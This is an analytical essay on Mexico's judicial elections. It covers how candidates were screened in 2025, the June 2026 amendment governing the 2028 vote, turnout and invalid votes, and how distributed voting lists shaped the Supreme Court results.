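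The campaign promise gives the reform some legitimacy. Anyone who followed the election could have expected the reform, and the coalition that proposed it won a clear majority of the vote. But amending Mexico's constitution requires more than a majority, so that one side cannot rewrite the rules alone. The coalition got the rest of its supermajority through the way Mexico allocates seats and from senators elected for other parties.

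The UN and the Inter-American system objected mostly to the reform's content. In July 2024 the UN rapporteur, Margaret Satterthwaite, wrote to the government that candidates might try to please voters or sponsors instead of following the law. The day after the Senate vote, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights expressed "grave concern". It objected to the haste, warned that organised crime could interfere in judicial elections, and noted that anonymous judges are incompatible with the American Convention on Human Rights. Following the correct procedure does not resolve any of these objections, except perhaps the one about haste, and Mexico had accepted the Convention's limits when it joined the treaty.

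Gargarella proposes a stricter test for amendments that change the rules of political competition. He argues that they should follow long public debate and broad agreement between government and opposition, and where possible should take effect only after the politicians who passed them have left office. No opposition party supported Mexico's amendment, and the first judicial election came eight months into Sheinbaum's six-year term.

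## How Mexico's candidates are chosen: the 2025 process and the rules for 2028

Mexico held its first judicial election on 1 June 2025, eight and a half months after López Obrador published the amendment. In that time officials had to decide which judgeships would be on the ballot, then find and screen candidates. The governing coalition controlled two of the three screening committees. The third, named by the judiciary, stopped work before it finished evaluating its applicants. A year after the vote, Congress rewrote the rules for the next election.

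### The posts and who could apply for them

The Senate drew lots to decide which circuit magistrates and district judges would face voters in 2025 and which in the second round, except for posts that were vacant or whose holders planned to retire. Judges drawn for 2025 had to campaign for their own jobs or give them up. The lottery was a fair way to choose because nobody could use the order of the elections to punish judges for particular rulings. But it decided only who went first, since all of them would eventually have to face election.

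With the national courts included, 881 federal posts were on the ballot. The figures below come from the observers' report in OEA.

| Post | Seats in 2025 | Minimum legal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 9 | 5 years |
| Disciplinary Tribunal | 5 | 5 years |
| Electoral Tribunal, Superior Chamber | 2 | 5 years |
| Electoral Tribunal, regional chambers | 15 | 5 years |
| Circuit magistrates | 464 | 3 years, in a relevant field |
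| District judges | 386 | None |

Applicants also needed a law degree with an average grade of at least 8 out of 10, and at least 9 in subjects related to the post. Grades are easy to check, but some Mexican law schools are more demanding than others. The other main requirements were a good reputation and no prison sentence for an intentional crime. Some people the observers met thought "good reputation" was so vague that it could be used to justify arbitrary exclusions.

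A new graduate could become a district judge in 2025 because the post required no experience. The rule kept supporters' promise to open the judiciary to outsiders, but it also made screening much more important, because a good degree and a clean record are weak evidence that someone can run a court.

The rules on party ties were also loose. Cabinet ministers, federal legislators, state governors and the attorney general had to have been out of office for a year before they could seek a seat on the national courts. But nothing stopped party leaders from standing. Members of the screening committees, by contrast, could not have held a national or state party leadership post in the previous three years. A party leader was therefore too partisan to help choose the candidates for the Supreme Court but could be one of them. (Bolivia barred party members from standing altogether, though this did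 not stop MAS from choosing the whole shortlist.)

Sitting judges whose posts were up for election could get on the ballot without screening. This was the only route that no committee could block, and many of these judges had won their posts through competitive exams.

### Three committees, three standards

Each branch of government named a committee of five lawyers between 31 October and 5 November 2024. The public had no chance to object to them. Several people told the OEA observers that the requirements for committee members were minimal, and that it was a mistake to give party-run branches a role in grading judges.

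The electoral law let each committee write its own rules, and no other body coordinated them. The judiciary's committee accepted applications only through its website. The legislature's website had technical problems, so its committee took thousands of applications by email. The legislature's committee also gave applicants time to correct formal mistakes in their paperwork, which the judiciary's committee did not. The committees checked documents against different databases.

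The three committees differed most in how they judged ability. The executive's committee checked the legal requirements and held interviews, some shorter than ten minutes. The legislature's committee did the same and also asked for a short essay on why applicants wanted to take part and how they saw a judge's work. Only the judiciary's committee planned a written exam on the law, adapted to the post. Several candidates admitted to the observers that they had applied through the other two committees, which the governing coalition controlled, because these demanded less.

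By 7 January 2025, nine weeks after the last committee was set up, all three committees had listed the applicants who met the basic requirements. They still had to assess suitability, rank the best applicants for each post, cut the lists to the permitted size by public draw, and get their branch's approval. Campaigns began on 30 March. Members of the executive's and legislature's committees told the observers that the workload was enormous for the time they had, and agreed that the process could be improved.

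Citizens could not challenge an applicant at any stage, although in Bolivia anyone with evidence could. Only rejected applicants could appeal. After the final lists came out, the media began to report accusations against some candidates. The leaders of both chambers of Congress then asked the INE to cancel 26 candidacies over alleged links to criminal groups. The INE replied that it had no power to do so, because checking candidates before the vote was the committees' job. It could only review the winners after the vote.

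### Why the judiciary's committee stopped

On 7 January a district judge in Michoacán ordered all three committees to halt, reasoning that the election would violate the labour rights of court officials who would lose their posts. The judiciary's committee stopped, but the executive's and legislature's committees replied that the judge had no authority over elections, appealed to the Electoral Tribunal and carried on.

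On 15 January the Electoral Tribunal ordered the process to continue, on the grounds that an amparo cannot stop an election. The judiciary's committee now had two conflicting orders and asked the Supreme Court which to follow. On 27 January, the Electoral Tribunal ruled that the committee had failed to resume its work and handed its functions to the Senate. The tribunal also ruled that the committee's list of eligible applicants would stay as it was, so the Senate would not carry out the missing evaluations.

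The Senate drew names by lot from that list and sent them to the Supreme Court for approval. The Court did not reach the eight votes needed to approve them, so the Senate sent the names to the INE itself.

Accounts differ on whether the committee's members resigned or only suspended their work. The OEA observers describe a suspension that began with the Michoacán order, so a resignation cannot have caused the halt. The Electoral Tribunal replaced the committee because it had not resumed the selection, a reason that would have applied whether or not its members had resigned.

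The committee had a reasonable legal argument for stopping. In a decision announced on 13 February, the Supreme Court held that the Electoral Tribunal could not cancel suspension orders in amparo cases, though it also told district judges to review the orders they had issued. But the reform affected judges on both sides. It threatened the jobs of the district judges and Supreme Court justices, and it had let the Electoral Tribunal's senior judges stay in office until 2027.

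In practical terms the halt was a mistake, or at least very damaging. It ended the only written exam in the process. The observers concluded that none of the candidates on the ballot had taken the thorough test of legal knowledge usual in the old competitions for judgeships. Many sitting judges had passed such a test earlier in their careers. The halt also let the Senate, where the coalition had a supermajority, run the last stage of the judiciary's own selection.

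### What a random draw can correct

Drawing the last few names by lot in public prevents a committee from promising anyone a place on the ballot, and makes it harder for politicians to trade places among themselves. But a draw can only select from the applicants the committee has kept. If the committee has already removed everyone likely to rule against the government, even an honest draw will produce only candidates the government likes.

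The effect depends on how many independent candidates survive the shortlist. Suppose a committee shortlists *m* people for a post, *k* of them independent of the governing party, and then draws *n* names. The chance that at least one independent candidate gets through is:

P = 1 − C(*m* − *k*, *n*) / C(*m*, *n*)

Under the rules for 2028, each committee will shortlist four people and draw two of them by lot. Ignoring the gender-balance rules, the chances are as follows, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* names from *a*.

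| Independent candidates among the four | Chance that at least one is drawn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 or 4 | 100% |

The coalition controlled the executive's committee through the president and the legislature's through its majorities in Congress. There is no public proof that either committee removed applicants for political reasons. But the committees' interviews and essays produced no marks that an outsider could compare, so political removals would have been easy to make and hard to detect.

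The Senate drew the judiciary's list by lot from everyone who met the basic requirements, so the coalition had no chance to pick favourites. It was probably the least political of the three lists, but also the least tested, because nobody had assessed whether the people on it could do the job. A strict filter gives power to whoever runs it, but a draw without one will let through some people who should not be judges. A lottery is best used to choose among people who have passed a demanding exam that no politician marks.

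### The amendment of June 2026

Mexico's governing party began trying to change the system soon after the vote. The Senado de la República's *Proyecto de Dictamen Minuta PJ* (2026), a draft committee opinion, lists the bills that led to the new amendment. The first, introduced by Morena deputy Carina Piceno Navarro in July 2025, would have banned judges from seeking re-election and required judicial elections to be held together with others. Another came from the opposition in March 2026. The Senate approved the final text on 28 May 2026, according to the Congreso de Durango, one of the state legislatures that had to vote on it. A majority of those legislatures had approved it by 1 June, after at most four days to consider it. Sheinbaum published it on 2 June.

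The official text, *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2026), postpones the second judicial election from 2027 to the first Sunday of June 2028 and changes how candidates are selected as follows.

| Stage | 2025 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate's call for candidates | Less than eight months before the vote | By 30 April 2027, 13 months before |
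| Criteria and tests | Each committee set its own | A coordinating commission sets them for all three |
| Exam | Planned only by the judiciary's committee, never held | Required |
| Each committee's shortlist for a post | Up to ten names | Four names |
| After the draw | As many names as the branch could nominate | Two names |
| Supreme Court votes to approve the judiciary's nominees | 8 of 11 appointed justices | 6 of 9 elected justices |

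Garrigues' *Mexico* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, gives the previous shortlist as ten.

The three committees elect coordinators from among their own members, and these coordinators make up the coordinating commission. The commission checks that applicants meet the legal requirements, sets the criteria and exams, and issues rules for the committees' work. After the draw, each branch nominates two people per post. The president nominates the executive's two, each chamber of Congress nominates one by a two-thirds vote of the members present, and the Supreme Court nominates the judiciary's two.

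The voting will change too. The INE will divide each judicial circuit into districts where people vote for only one candidate per legal speciality. It will assign candidates to these districts at random. Ballots will show each candidate's full name, which branch nominated them, and whether they already hold the post. Polling staff will count the votes on site, unlike in 2025.

Supporters said the amendment would make elections better organised and candidates better qualified. Javier Corral, who chairs the Senate's justice committee, said that adjusting the timetable would allow a better election, according to a press digest by IECM, Mexico City's electoral institute. When Chiapas adopted the same rules for its state courts, legislators said they wanted candidates to prove their knowledge, experience, academic preparation and integrity (Cuarto Poder's *Aprueba Congreso reforma del Poder Judicial*).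 These are good reasons, but by giving them, supporters effectively admitted that the first election had not met these standards.

Several of the changes respond directly to complaints by the OEA observers, who had asked for common criteria, a compulsory exam and more time to review candidates. The observers also wanted the exam to be anonymous, but the amendment does not require this. They wanted every post to require some legal experience, but a new graduate can still become a district judge. Most importantly, they wanted a single screening body independent of all three branches. The amendment instead keeps the three committees and adds a commission drawn from them.

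Some of the other changes correct problems in how the courts operate. With the full Court's approval, the Supreme Court may divide its work between two sections, which should help make up for the loss of its old chambers. If a justice leaves, the runner-up of the same gender takes the seat for the rest of the term, so the president cannot fill the vacancy, though the runner-up will usually have come through the same nomination process. When a circuit magistrate or district judge leaves, the post is filled at the next election. Judges who want to run for a different post must first resign irrevocably. The Disciplinary Tribunal will still evaluate newly elected judges in their first year, a practice the observers had criticised for turning elections into provisional appointments.

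### What the new date changes

Because the election was postponed from 2027 to 2028, the half of the circuit magistrates and district judges who did not face election in 2025 will stay in office for another year, until the winners are sworn in on 1 September 2028. Many of them won their posts under the old exam system, so they do not owe them to the new nomination process. If the government had only wanted to replace judges quickly, it would have kept the 2027 date.

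The same delay extends the terms of the senior Electoral Tribunal judges who were due to leave in 2027. They may also run for new terms in 2028, when their court will settle disputes over the other judicial contests and the Supreme Court will handle disputes over their own seats. Mexico's extension is less worrying than Bolivia's, where judges extended their own terms with no fixed end date, because it was made by constitutional amendment and has a fixed end date. But judges who want another term under the new system now have a reason to keep politicians on their side.

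The amendment also changes the date of presidential recall votes, in which citizens decide whether a president should finish the term. If enough people request one, it will be held with that year's elections on the first Sunday of June in the fourth year of the term. Under Sheinbaum that would be 4 June 2028, the day of the judicial election.

Holding a recall vote on the same day could raise turnout for the judicial ballot and would cost less than running separate election days. But it would also draw people who come to support or oppose the president, and their judicial ballots would show which candidates the president nominated. Critics of judicial elections had feared this kind of surge for one party. The amendment requires electoral authorities to keep party representatives out of the judicial vote, but party activists will still have strong reason to campaign that day.

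### Who will control the nominations

The new rules make it harder for a committee to favour people through lax tests. If the commission uses a difficult exam and publishes the marks, a committee will find it hard to explain why a weak applicant was among the final four. Random assignment to districts also stops anyone from placing a favoured candidate where the party is strongest.

However, the amendment sets no voting rule for the commission. If it decides by majority, the coordinators from the executive's and legislature's committees can outvote the one from the judiciary. In 2025 the judiciary's committee could plan a harder exam than the others. In 2028 it will have to follow the commission's criteria, which could be used to prevent a stricter exam. An exam can also be given too little weight, as happened in Bolivia's second judicial election.

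Cutting the shortlist to four should likewise raise the average quality of candidates if the marking is honest. But it also makes it easier for a committee to list only loyal candidates, because it now has to find four per post instead of as many as ten. Someone on a list of four has a one-in-two chance of being among the two names drawn, compared with one in five on a list of ten.

The 2025 vote, rather than the 2026 amendment, made the most important change in who controls the nominations. In 2025 the judiciary was the only branch outside the coalition's control, and the appointed Supreme Court refused to approve the list that the Senate had drawn. The elected Court that replaced it has six justices who came through the executive's committee and three whom López Obrador had originally appointed. Six votes are enough to approve the judiciary's nominees, so the first group could do so alone.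 Four justices can still block a name, as before. This does not prove that the Court is captured, but the people who put the justices there can reasonably expect some sympathy from them.

For each post, the president nominates two candidates, the Supreme Court nominates two, and each chamber of Congress nominates one by a two-thirds vote, which the coalition can provide. Each of the six nominees will therefore need approval from the president, a chamber that the coalition dominates, or an aligned Court. The observers pointed to a UN recommendation that only bodies independent of the political branches should take part in appointing judges. Mexico's system is now further from that recommendation than it was in 2025.

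Two routes remain less certain for the coalition. The first is the Chamber of Deputies. Mexicans will elect a new Chamber in June 2027, and it will probably vote on the nominees for 2028. The coalition won 364 seats in 2024. If it lost 31 of them, it would fall below two-thirds of a full Chamber, and opposition deputies could block the Chamber's nominee. Bolivia's opposition gained a similar power after 2020 and eventually got a list that MAS had not written alone. But a Mexican opposition would have less bargaining power, because it could block only one nominee in six.

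The second is the sitting judges, who can still run to keep their seats. In 2028 many of them will be judges who won their posts by exam, and the ballots will identify them as incumbents. They may be voters' best chance to choose someone the coalition did not nominate. That chance will not last, because in later elections most sitting judges will have come through the new system.

The labels on the ballot will help voters use that choice if they know what the labels mean. A voter who distrusts the government can avoid its nominees. But the president's name on a nomination also works much like a party endorsement, in an election that officially has no parties. If the president is popular in June 2028, the label will help candidates who may be unknown to almost everyone who votes for them. A label naming the judiciary could also mislead voters, who may read it as a sign of independence from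 the government.

### The missing implementing law

The amendment gave Congress 90 days, until 1 September 2026, to pass the laws needed to carry it out, but Congress did not do so. On 1 December, Robles de la Rosa (2026), in *Pendientes en el Senado*, reported that the Senate, despite its promise, would not pass the judicial law in the session ending on 10 December. In 2024, Congress changed the electoral law within a month of the first amendment, and it changed the law on the organisation of the courts by 20 December, as slides from the TEPJF show.

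The states were slow too. They had 60 days to change their constitutions, but the State of Mexico, the country's most populous, finished only in September (Diario Amanecer's *Renovación del Poder Judicial mexiquense concluirá en 2028* (2026)). Querétaro's change was still in committee around the end of October, when the committee approved it unanimously (GlobalMedia's *Aprueban en comisión la actualización de la Reforma Judicial* (2026)).

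Until Congress acts, the constitutional text applies directly, and existing electoral laws fill the gaps where they do not conflict with it. In 2025 the INE had to issue 308 agreements to cover what the law had left out. The constitution normally requires electoral laws to be published at least 90 days before the process they govern begins. Congress exempted the 2025 election from that rule, but the 2026 amendment contains no such exemption. The Senate's call for candidates is due by 30 April 2027, so Congress still has time to pass the law, but not much.

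The most important gap is what happens if a branch refuses to approve the names drawn by lot. In October 2024 senators considered a clause giving the branches a virtual veto over candidates, but withdrew it after criticism that it contradicted the reform (Palco Quintanarroense's *Morena aprueba en lo general reformas al Poder Judicial en el Senado* (2024)). If a new draw followed each veto, a president or a chamber could keep rejecting names until the lottery produced the ones they wanted. A simple safeguard would be to let a branch reject a nominee only for failing a legal requirement, and to require it to publish its reasons.

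The law should also settle who writes and marks the exams, whether the marking is anonymous and how much the result counts. If Congress leaves these questions open, the coordinating commission can decide them in its own rules.

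## Mexico's vote of June 2025: ballots, voting lists and results

On 1 June 2025 about 13 million Mexicans, or 13% of registered voters, took part in the country's first judicial election. Turnout in the presidential election a year earlier had been 61%. Before the vote, voting lists (*acordeones*, slang for students' crib sheets) circulated showing which candidate numbers to write on the ballot. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats had appeared on these lists.

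### What a voter faced

Each voter received six federal ballots in different colours: one each for the Supreme Court, the Disciplinary Tribunal, the two levels of the Electoral Tribunal, the circuit magistrates and the district judges. Nineteen states also elected local judges that day, which added three to seven ballots and brought the total to 13 in Chihuahua and Tlaxcala.

In other Mexican elections, voters mark a party's emblem. In June 2025 they had to find each candidate's number in a printed list and copy it by hand into a box at the top of the ballot. The Supreme Court ballot had 64 candidates and nine boxes, five for women and four for men. A ballot for district judges could have ten boxes, colour-coded by legal speciality. Some ballots had more than 150 names on a single page, according to one of the nine studies by academics and civil-society groups collected in *Elecciones judiciales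 2025* (Campos and Ramírez Reynoso 2026).

The ballots showed no party affiliations. Initials beside each name showed which branch of government had nominated the candidate, or that the person was a sitting judge. The OEA observers heard complaints that this could steer voters and recommended removing the initials.

At the polling stations the observers visited, people typically took 15 to 20 minutes to vote, and some older voters took up to an hour. The observers thought that with a higher turnout some people would probably not have been able to vote. Part of the reason was that the INE had asked for 13.2 billion pesos and received 6.2 billion, so it planned about 84,000 polling stations, half as many as in 2024. Sheinbaum had objected to the original request in November 2024, saying that the election could cost less. Moreno and Velázquez Grunstein (2026) write in *Tres visiones sobre las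 elecciones judiciales 2025* that the INE was so short of time and money that it stopped looking for the best solution to each problem and settled for the least risky one.

Most voters could also vote for only some of the judges who would serve them. The INE divided the country into 60 electoral districts so that nobody would have to choose more than ten district judges. Mexico City got 11 of these districts, and each voted for only a fraction of the capital's judges. Some specialised courts there, including those for economic competition and telecommunications, have jurisdiction over the whole country, but only part of the capital voted for their members.

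The INE assigned candidates to districts at random. In some places this left only one woman or one man running for the one post reserved for that gender, so that candidate was certain to win. Candidates challenged the assignments before the vote, but a majority of the Electoral Tribunal's judges upheld them.

### Campaigns without advertising

Candidates had 60 days to campaign, from 30 March to 28 May. They could travel, give interviews, join debates and post on social media, but could not accept donations or buy advertising anywhere, including online. The state gave them no money, so they paid for everything themselves.

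The INE capped spending at 1,468,841 pesos (about $76,500) for a national Supreme Court campaign and at 220,326 pesos for a district judgeship. Presidential candidates in 2024 could spend 450 times as much as Supreme Court candidates. INE officials defended the low caps by saying that judicial candidates had no advertising to pay for and that a high cap would have favoured the rich. This is a fair point about equality between candidates, but low caps do not help voters find out who the candidates are.

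The INE used its own radio and television time to explain how to vote and gave none of it to the candidates. It published their profiles on a website, although almost 27% of Mexican households have no internet access. Only seven of the 38 candidates for the Disciplinary Tribunal voluntarily published the declarations of assets, taxes and interests that civil-society groups had asked for.

The ballots had so many names, and voters had so little information, that most people needed some kind of note to fill them in. The spending rules applied to candidates who reported their costs, but people who anonymously printed voting lists reported nothing.

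### Turnout and invalid votes

The figures below come from Hernández Quintana's *¿Error técnico o veto ciudadano?* (2026). The invalid votes include blank votes and marks that do not identify a candidate.

| Office | Turnout | Invalid votes | Votes for the leading candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 13.0% | 22.8% | 5.3% |
| Disciplinary Tribunal | 13.0% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Electoral Tribunal, Superior Chamber | 13.0% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
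| Electoral Tribunal, regional chambers | 13.0% | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| Circuit magistrates | 12.9% | 30.1% | 35.7% |
| District judges | 12.9% | 29.8% | 31.9% |

In ordinary federal elections, about 3.4% of votes are invalid. The last two columns, however, show shares of votes, not of voters. Hugo Aguilar, who came first in the Supreme Court contest, received 6,195,612 votes. If that was 5.3% of the total, there were about 117 million votes, or nine for each of the 13 million people who took part. The total must therefore include boxes that people left empty, so someone who filled in only six of the nine boxes would have added three invalid votes.

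About 48% of the people who voted wrote the number of Aguilar, the leading candidate. Hernández Quintana finds it revealing that invalid votes far outnumbered Aguilar's, but the comparison is unfair because each person had nine votes, so no candidate could get more than 11.1% of the total. Sara Irene Herrerías, the winner with the fewest votes, got 3,268,411, from about 25% of voters. Both results are weak because of low turnout, which reduces these shares to roughly 6% and 3% of the electorate.

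Hernández Quintana compares the 32 states using linear regression to find out why so many votes were invalid. The researcher uses four models to test whether invalid votes were more common where people saw institutions as partisan, where they had less schooling and information, where they had often voted against the party in power, and where elections were normally more competitive. Hernández Quintana concludes that invalid votes were mostly a form of dissent, and that error, apathy and ignorance explain less of the total.

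That conclusion seems too strong. Thirty-two states are a small sample, the data on attitudes come from a 2020 survey, and state averages cannot show why individuals left a box empty. The differences between offices also suggest that the ballots themselves caused part of the problem. Someone protesting against the whole election would presumably have spoiled all six ballots, but 19.6% of votes were invalid in the simplest contest, where people chose two names from 15, compared with about 30% on the long ballots for magistrates and district judges. Protest may account for a good part of the 19.6%, but the additional ten percentage points on the long ballots look more like confusion or fatigue.

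Mexicans who disliked their judicial election could stay at home, because voting is nominally compulsory but nobody enforces it. So although Bolivia had far more invalid votes, Mexicans were not necessarily happier with their election. In Mexico's Supreme Court contest, valid votes amounted to about 10% of what the whole electorate could have cast. In Bolivia's 2017 election, when opponents of the government urged people to spoil their ballots, about 29% of registered voters cast a valid vote for the Supreme Court.

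### Who won

The Centro de Investigación de Crímenes Atroces (CICA), a research group that wrote a chapter in Campos and Ramírez Reynoso, traced which branch of government had nominated each winner. This table gives the totals.

| Body | Winners | Executive's nominees, alone or jointly | Nominees of only the legislature, the judiciary or both | No nomination, listed as in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
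| Supreme Court | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Disciplinary Tribunal | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Electoral Tribunal, Superior Chamber | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Electoral Tribunal, regional chambers | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Circuit magistrates | 435 | 283 | 125 | 27 |
| District judges | 377 | 221 | 118 | 38 |

According to CICA's summary, the executive nominated all nine Supreme Court winners, alone or jointly, but CICA's own data show that it nominated six, four alone and two with the legislature. The other three, Lenia Batres, Yasmín Esquivel and Loretta Ortiz, were sitting justices who needed no nomination. López Obrador had appointed all three, so the lower count does not make the Court look much more independent of the governing party.

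None of the 21 candidates with the judiciary's backing won a seat on the Supreme Court. Apart from the sitting justices there were 61 candidates, and the executive had nominated 27 of them, alone or jointly. If nominations had made no difference, the chance of all six open seats going to those 27 would have been:

C(27, 6) / C(61, 6) ≈ 0.5%

This calculation ignores the division of seats by gender, but a chance of about 1 in 190 is small enough to rule out luck as a serious explanation.

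CICA also calls it inexplicable that two winners could run for the Disciplinary Tribunal as incumbents, since the tribunal was new. The likely reason is that both sat on the Federal Judicial Council, which the tribunal was replacing.

The executive's nominees won 65% of the magistrates' posts and 59% of the district judgeships, although CICA's summary gives 42% for the judgeships. CICA treats the legislature's nominees as a counterweight to the executive's, which probably understates the governing coalition's influence, because the coalition also controlled the legislature's screening committee. In total, 386 of the 435 magistrates (89%) and 302 of the 377 district judges (80%) had a nomination from at least one of the coalition's two committees. Only 59 winners in the two groups came from the judiciary's list alone.

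A nomination is weak evidence of loyalty. CICA acknowledges that some sitting judges, many of whom had been judges for years, asked for the executive's endorsement because they thought it would help them win.

### Monterrey and Michoacán

Results varied a good deal by place. The executive had nominated every winning magistrate in Oaxaca and 79 of 94 in Mexico City. CICA's main exception is the Electoral Tribunal's regional chamber in Monterrey, where the executive had nominated nine of the 19 candidates but none of the three winners. Monterrey is in Nuevo León, a state governed by the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano, and CICA concludes that strong local opponents can neutralise the federal government.

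This may be partly true, but two of the three winners came from the legislature's list, which the coalition also controlled. Voters across several states elected the chamber, so one state's government cannot fully explain the result. The result also looks less unusual beside those of the other regional chambers. CICA says the executive dominated all four of them, but only by counting sitting judges as the executive's. Without them, the executive's nominees won only one of three seats in Xalapa and one of three in Mexico City.

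In Michoacán the executive had nominated one of the nine winning district judges, or 11%. CICA suggests that violence and powerful local groups may have influenced this result, but it offers no direct evidence, and nine posts are too few to say much about the state. CICA's summary wrongly applies the 11% figure to the state's magistrates, five of whom were the executive's nominees.

### What CICA found in the voting lists

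CICA documented 69 voting lists, including at least one from every state, and 62 named candidates for the Supreme Court. Some lists were identical in several states. CICA then picked one list per state at random and compared these 32 with the results.

Together, the 32 lists named 30 of the 64 Supreme Court candidates. Each of the nine winners appeared on at least 25 lists. In 20 states, the list named exactly the nine winners.

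| Winner | Votes | Lists, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Aguilar | 6,195,612 | 25 |
| Lenia Batres | 5,802,019 | 31 |
| Yasmín Esquivel | 5,310,993 | 29 |
| Loretta Ortiz | 5,012,094 | 28 |
| María Estela Ríos | 4,729,803 | 29 |
| Giovanni Figueroa | 3,655,748 | 26 |
| Irving Espinosa | 3,587,951 | 25 |
| Arístides Guerrero | 3,584,825 | 25 |
| Sara Irene Herrerías | 3,268,411 | 25 |

CICA also compared lists with results for the lower courts in a few states. In Aguascalientes, Nayarit, Sonora and Zacatecas, every magistrate on the list won, as did all six listed district judges in Nayarit. CICA puts the success rate of listed candidates at 75% to 100%, but its annex includes two lists of magistrates with rates of 67% and 50%.

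The sample is less representative than a random draw suggests, because CICA could draw only from lists it had found. Many of these were on Facebook and X, and a list that spreads widely online is easier to find than one handed out in a single neighbourhood. Nobody knows how many voters received a list or used one. But there are billions of ways to choose nine people from 64, so the agreement between the lists means that the people who made them must have coordinated or copied from each other.

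### How a small bloc can win every seat

A list does not need many followers to decide an election like this. Suppose that every voter picks nine of the 64 candidates at random. Each candidate then gets votes from 9/64 of the voters, or about 14%. Now suppose that a share *f* of voters copy the same list, while the rest go on choosing at random. The share of voters who support each candidate becomes:

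- on the list: *f* + (1 − *f*) × 9/64
- not on the list: (1 − *f*) × 9/64

| Share of voters copying the list | Listed candidates | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| 25% | 35.5% | 10.5% |

If 10% of voters follow the list, its candidates win all nine seats. The gap between listed and unlisted candidates always equals *f*, the share of voters who follow the list, so in this model even 1% would be enough.

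The example simplifies real elections by assuming that there is only one list, that everyone fills in all nine boxes, and that all candidates are equally well known. It also ignores the separate seats for women and men. The assumption of equal popularity matters most, because a famous candidate can beat a list. This happens only if the candidate's support among the other voters exceeds that of the weakest listed rival by more than *f*/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of voters following the list. If 10% of voters follow the list, the famous candidate needs a lead of just over 11 percentage points among the rest.

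Low turnout made such a bloc much more powerful. Ten percent of the people who voted in June 2025 is about 1.3 million people, or just over 1% of the electorate. At 60% turnout, they would have been about 2% of voters, and a popular outsider could have overcome them with a lead of a little over two points among everyone else.

### Did the lists decide the result?

CICA describes the link between lists and votes as direct and exponential, and concludes that the lists replaced the popular vote. Its evidence alone does not show this, because whoever wrote the lists may have picked people who were going to win anyway. Batres, Esquivel and Ortiz, three of the four candidates with the most votes, were already on the Court and had been in the news for years, so they would have been sensible guesses for any list. Aguilar got the most votes despite appearing on fewer lists than five of the other winners.

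The boycott is another possible explanation. Some opposition politicians and civic groups had urged people not to vote, and opponents of the reform marched in Mexico City on election day. Those who voted were therefore probably friendlier to the government than the country as a whole. They could identify the executive's nominees by the initials on the ballot and support them without a list.

This explains well why the executive's nominees did better than the judiciary's, but not why the same few nominees won. Government supporters who relied on the initials had 27 candidates to choose from for six open seats, and with millions of them voting, their votes would have spread across all 27. Voters must have had some other guide to which six to choose, and the lists are the most obvious one.

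Anyone who copied the winning list in full voted for Herrerías, who received 3.27 million votes, so no more than about a quarter of voters can have done so. At least 2.9 million people must then have written Aguilar's number without voting for all nine winners, so the lists were not the only reason for Aguilar's success. But Figueroa, Espinosa and Guerrero finished within about 71,000 votes of each other. Such close totals would be expected if the three drew most of their votes from the same lists, and unlikely if they had separate followings.

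The lists probably decided who took the last few seats and may have made little difference to the sitting justices. A better test would compare a candidate's results in states where the common list included them with their results in states where it did not.

Opponents of the reform also gave up a chance to beat the government list by staying away. In the simple model, a rival list with 1.5 million followers would have beaten a government list with 1.3 million. But opponents would have had to find nine acceptable names among candidates whom the coalition's committees had mostly chosen, and to take part in an election they considered illegitimate.

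### Who made the lists

Most of the lists were anonymous. Some carried the mark "4T", for "Fourth Transformation", Morena's name for its political project. One in Baja California named a citizens' assembly that supported the project. Others mentioned the government's welfare programmes or the Servidores de la Nación, the federal workers who sign people up for them. The OEA observers heard allegations that parties and local governments were handing out lists.

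CICA concludes that the federal executive orchestrated the operation. The evidence points towards the governing movement but does not show who gave the orders. Anyone can print a logo, and a governor, party organiser or ambitious candidate could have paid for a list without instructions from the presidency. CICA also found the name of Samuel García, the Movimiento Ciudadano governor of Nuevo León, on one of the lists, so people other than Morena's supporters may also have made them.

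The legal position depends partly on these details. Parties and newspapers in many countries openly recommend candidates, but Mexican law prohibits public servants from using public resources to influence a vote, and the rules excluded parties from the judicial contest altogether. The OEA observers said that mass distribution, or distribution by public servants, could amount to illegal propaganda and possibly to coercion. An official who gives nine candidate numbers to people who depend on a welfare payment may put pressure on them without saying anything else, which is not comparable to a neighbour sharing the same numbers.

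### Orders, fines and excluded polling stations

On 29 May, three days before the vote, the INE's council ordered people not to hand out voting lists, and the Electoral Tribunal upheld the order on 31 May. By then people had been distributing lists for days, and the INE had few ways to collect them. On election day, prosecutors received further complaints about lists. Several national observers also told the OEA mission that political parties were coordinating their work, which the INE's rules prohibited.

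The counting procedure made some people more suspicious. Polling staff in Mexico normally count the votes on the spot, but the INE estimated that this could take days with so many candidates. So staff sorted the ballots by type and sent them to 300 district offices, where other teams counted them. Polling staff also sealed unused ballots in bags instead of crossing them out. The INE had practical reasons for both changes, but local party workers and neighbours could no longer check a polling station's result against the official total.

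Officials found apparently stuffed ballot boxes, ballots that had never been folded, and polling stations with implausibly high turnout. Marcos del Rosario, a legal scholar at the Jesuit university ITESO, writes in Campos and Ramírez Reynoso that such problems led to the annulment of 1,322 polling stations. That was about 1.6% of the total, too few to explain the national result.

In July the INE fined 177 winners for appearing on voting lists. Del Rosario considers the fines too small to deter anyone, and proposes disqualifying candidates who benefit from a proven operation. The fines do look small beside a term of nine or 12 years. But disqualification could punish candidates for something they did not do, and it would give their opponents a reason to print lists naming them. Del Rosario also wants candidates to disown any list that names them as soon as they learn of it, which would reduce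 that danger.

### Two divided votes to uphold the result

In June 2025 the INE's council voted six to five to declare the Supreme Court election valid. The Electoral Tribunal received more than 180 challenges to the judicial elections. In August its Superior Chamber voted three to two against a proposal to annul the Supreme Court election. The chamber had five members because the Senate had left two seats vacant.

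The majority wanted proof of specific irregularities and proof that they had changed the outcome. In one case del Rosario describes, the tribunal decided that the complainants had not proved the irregularity and did not consider whether it could have affected the result. Only candidates, not voters or civic groups, could bring these challenges.

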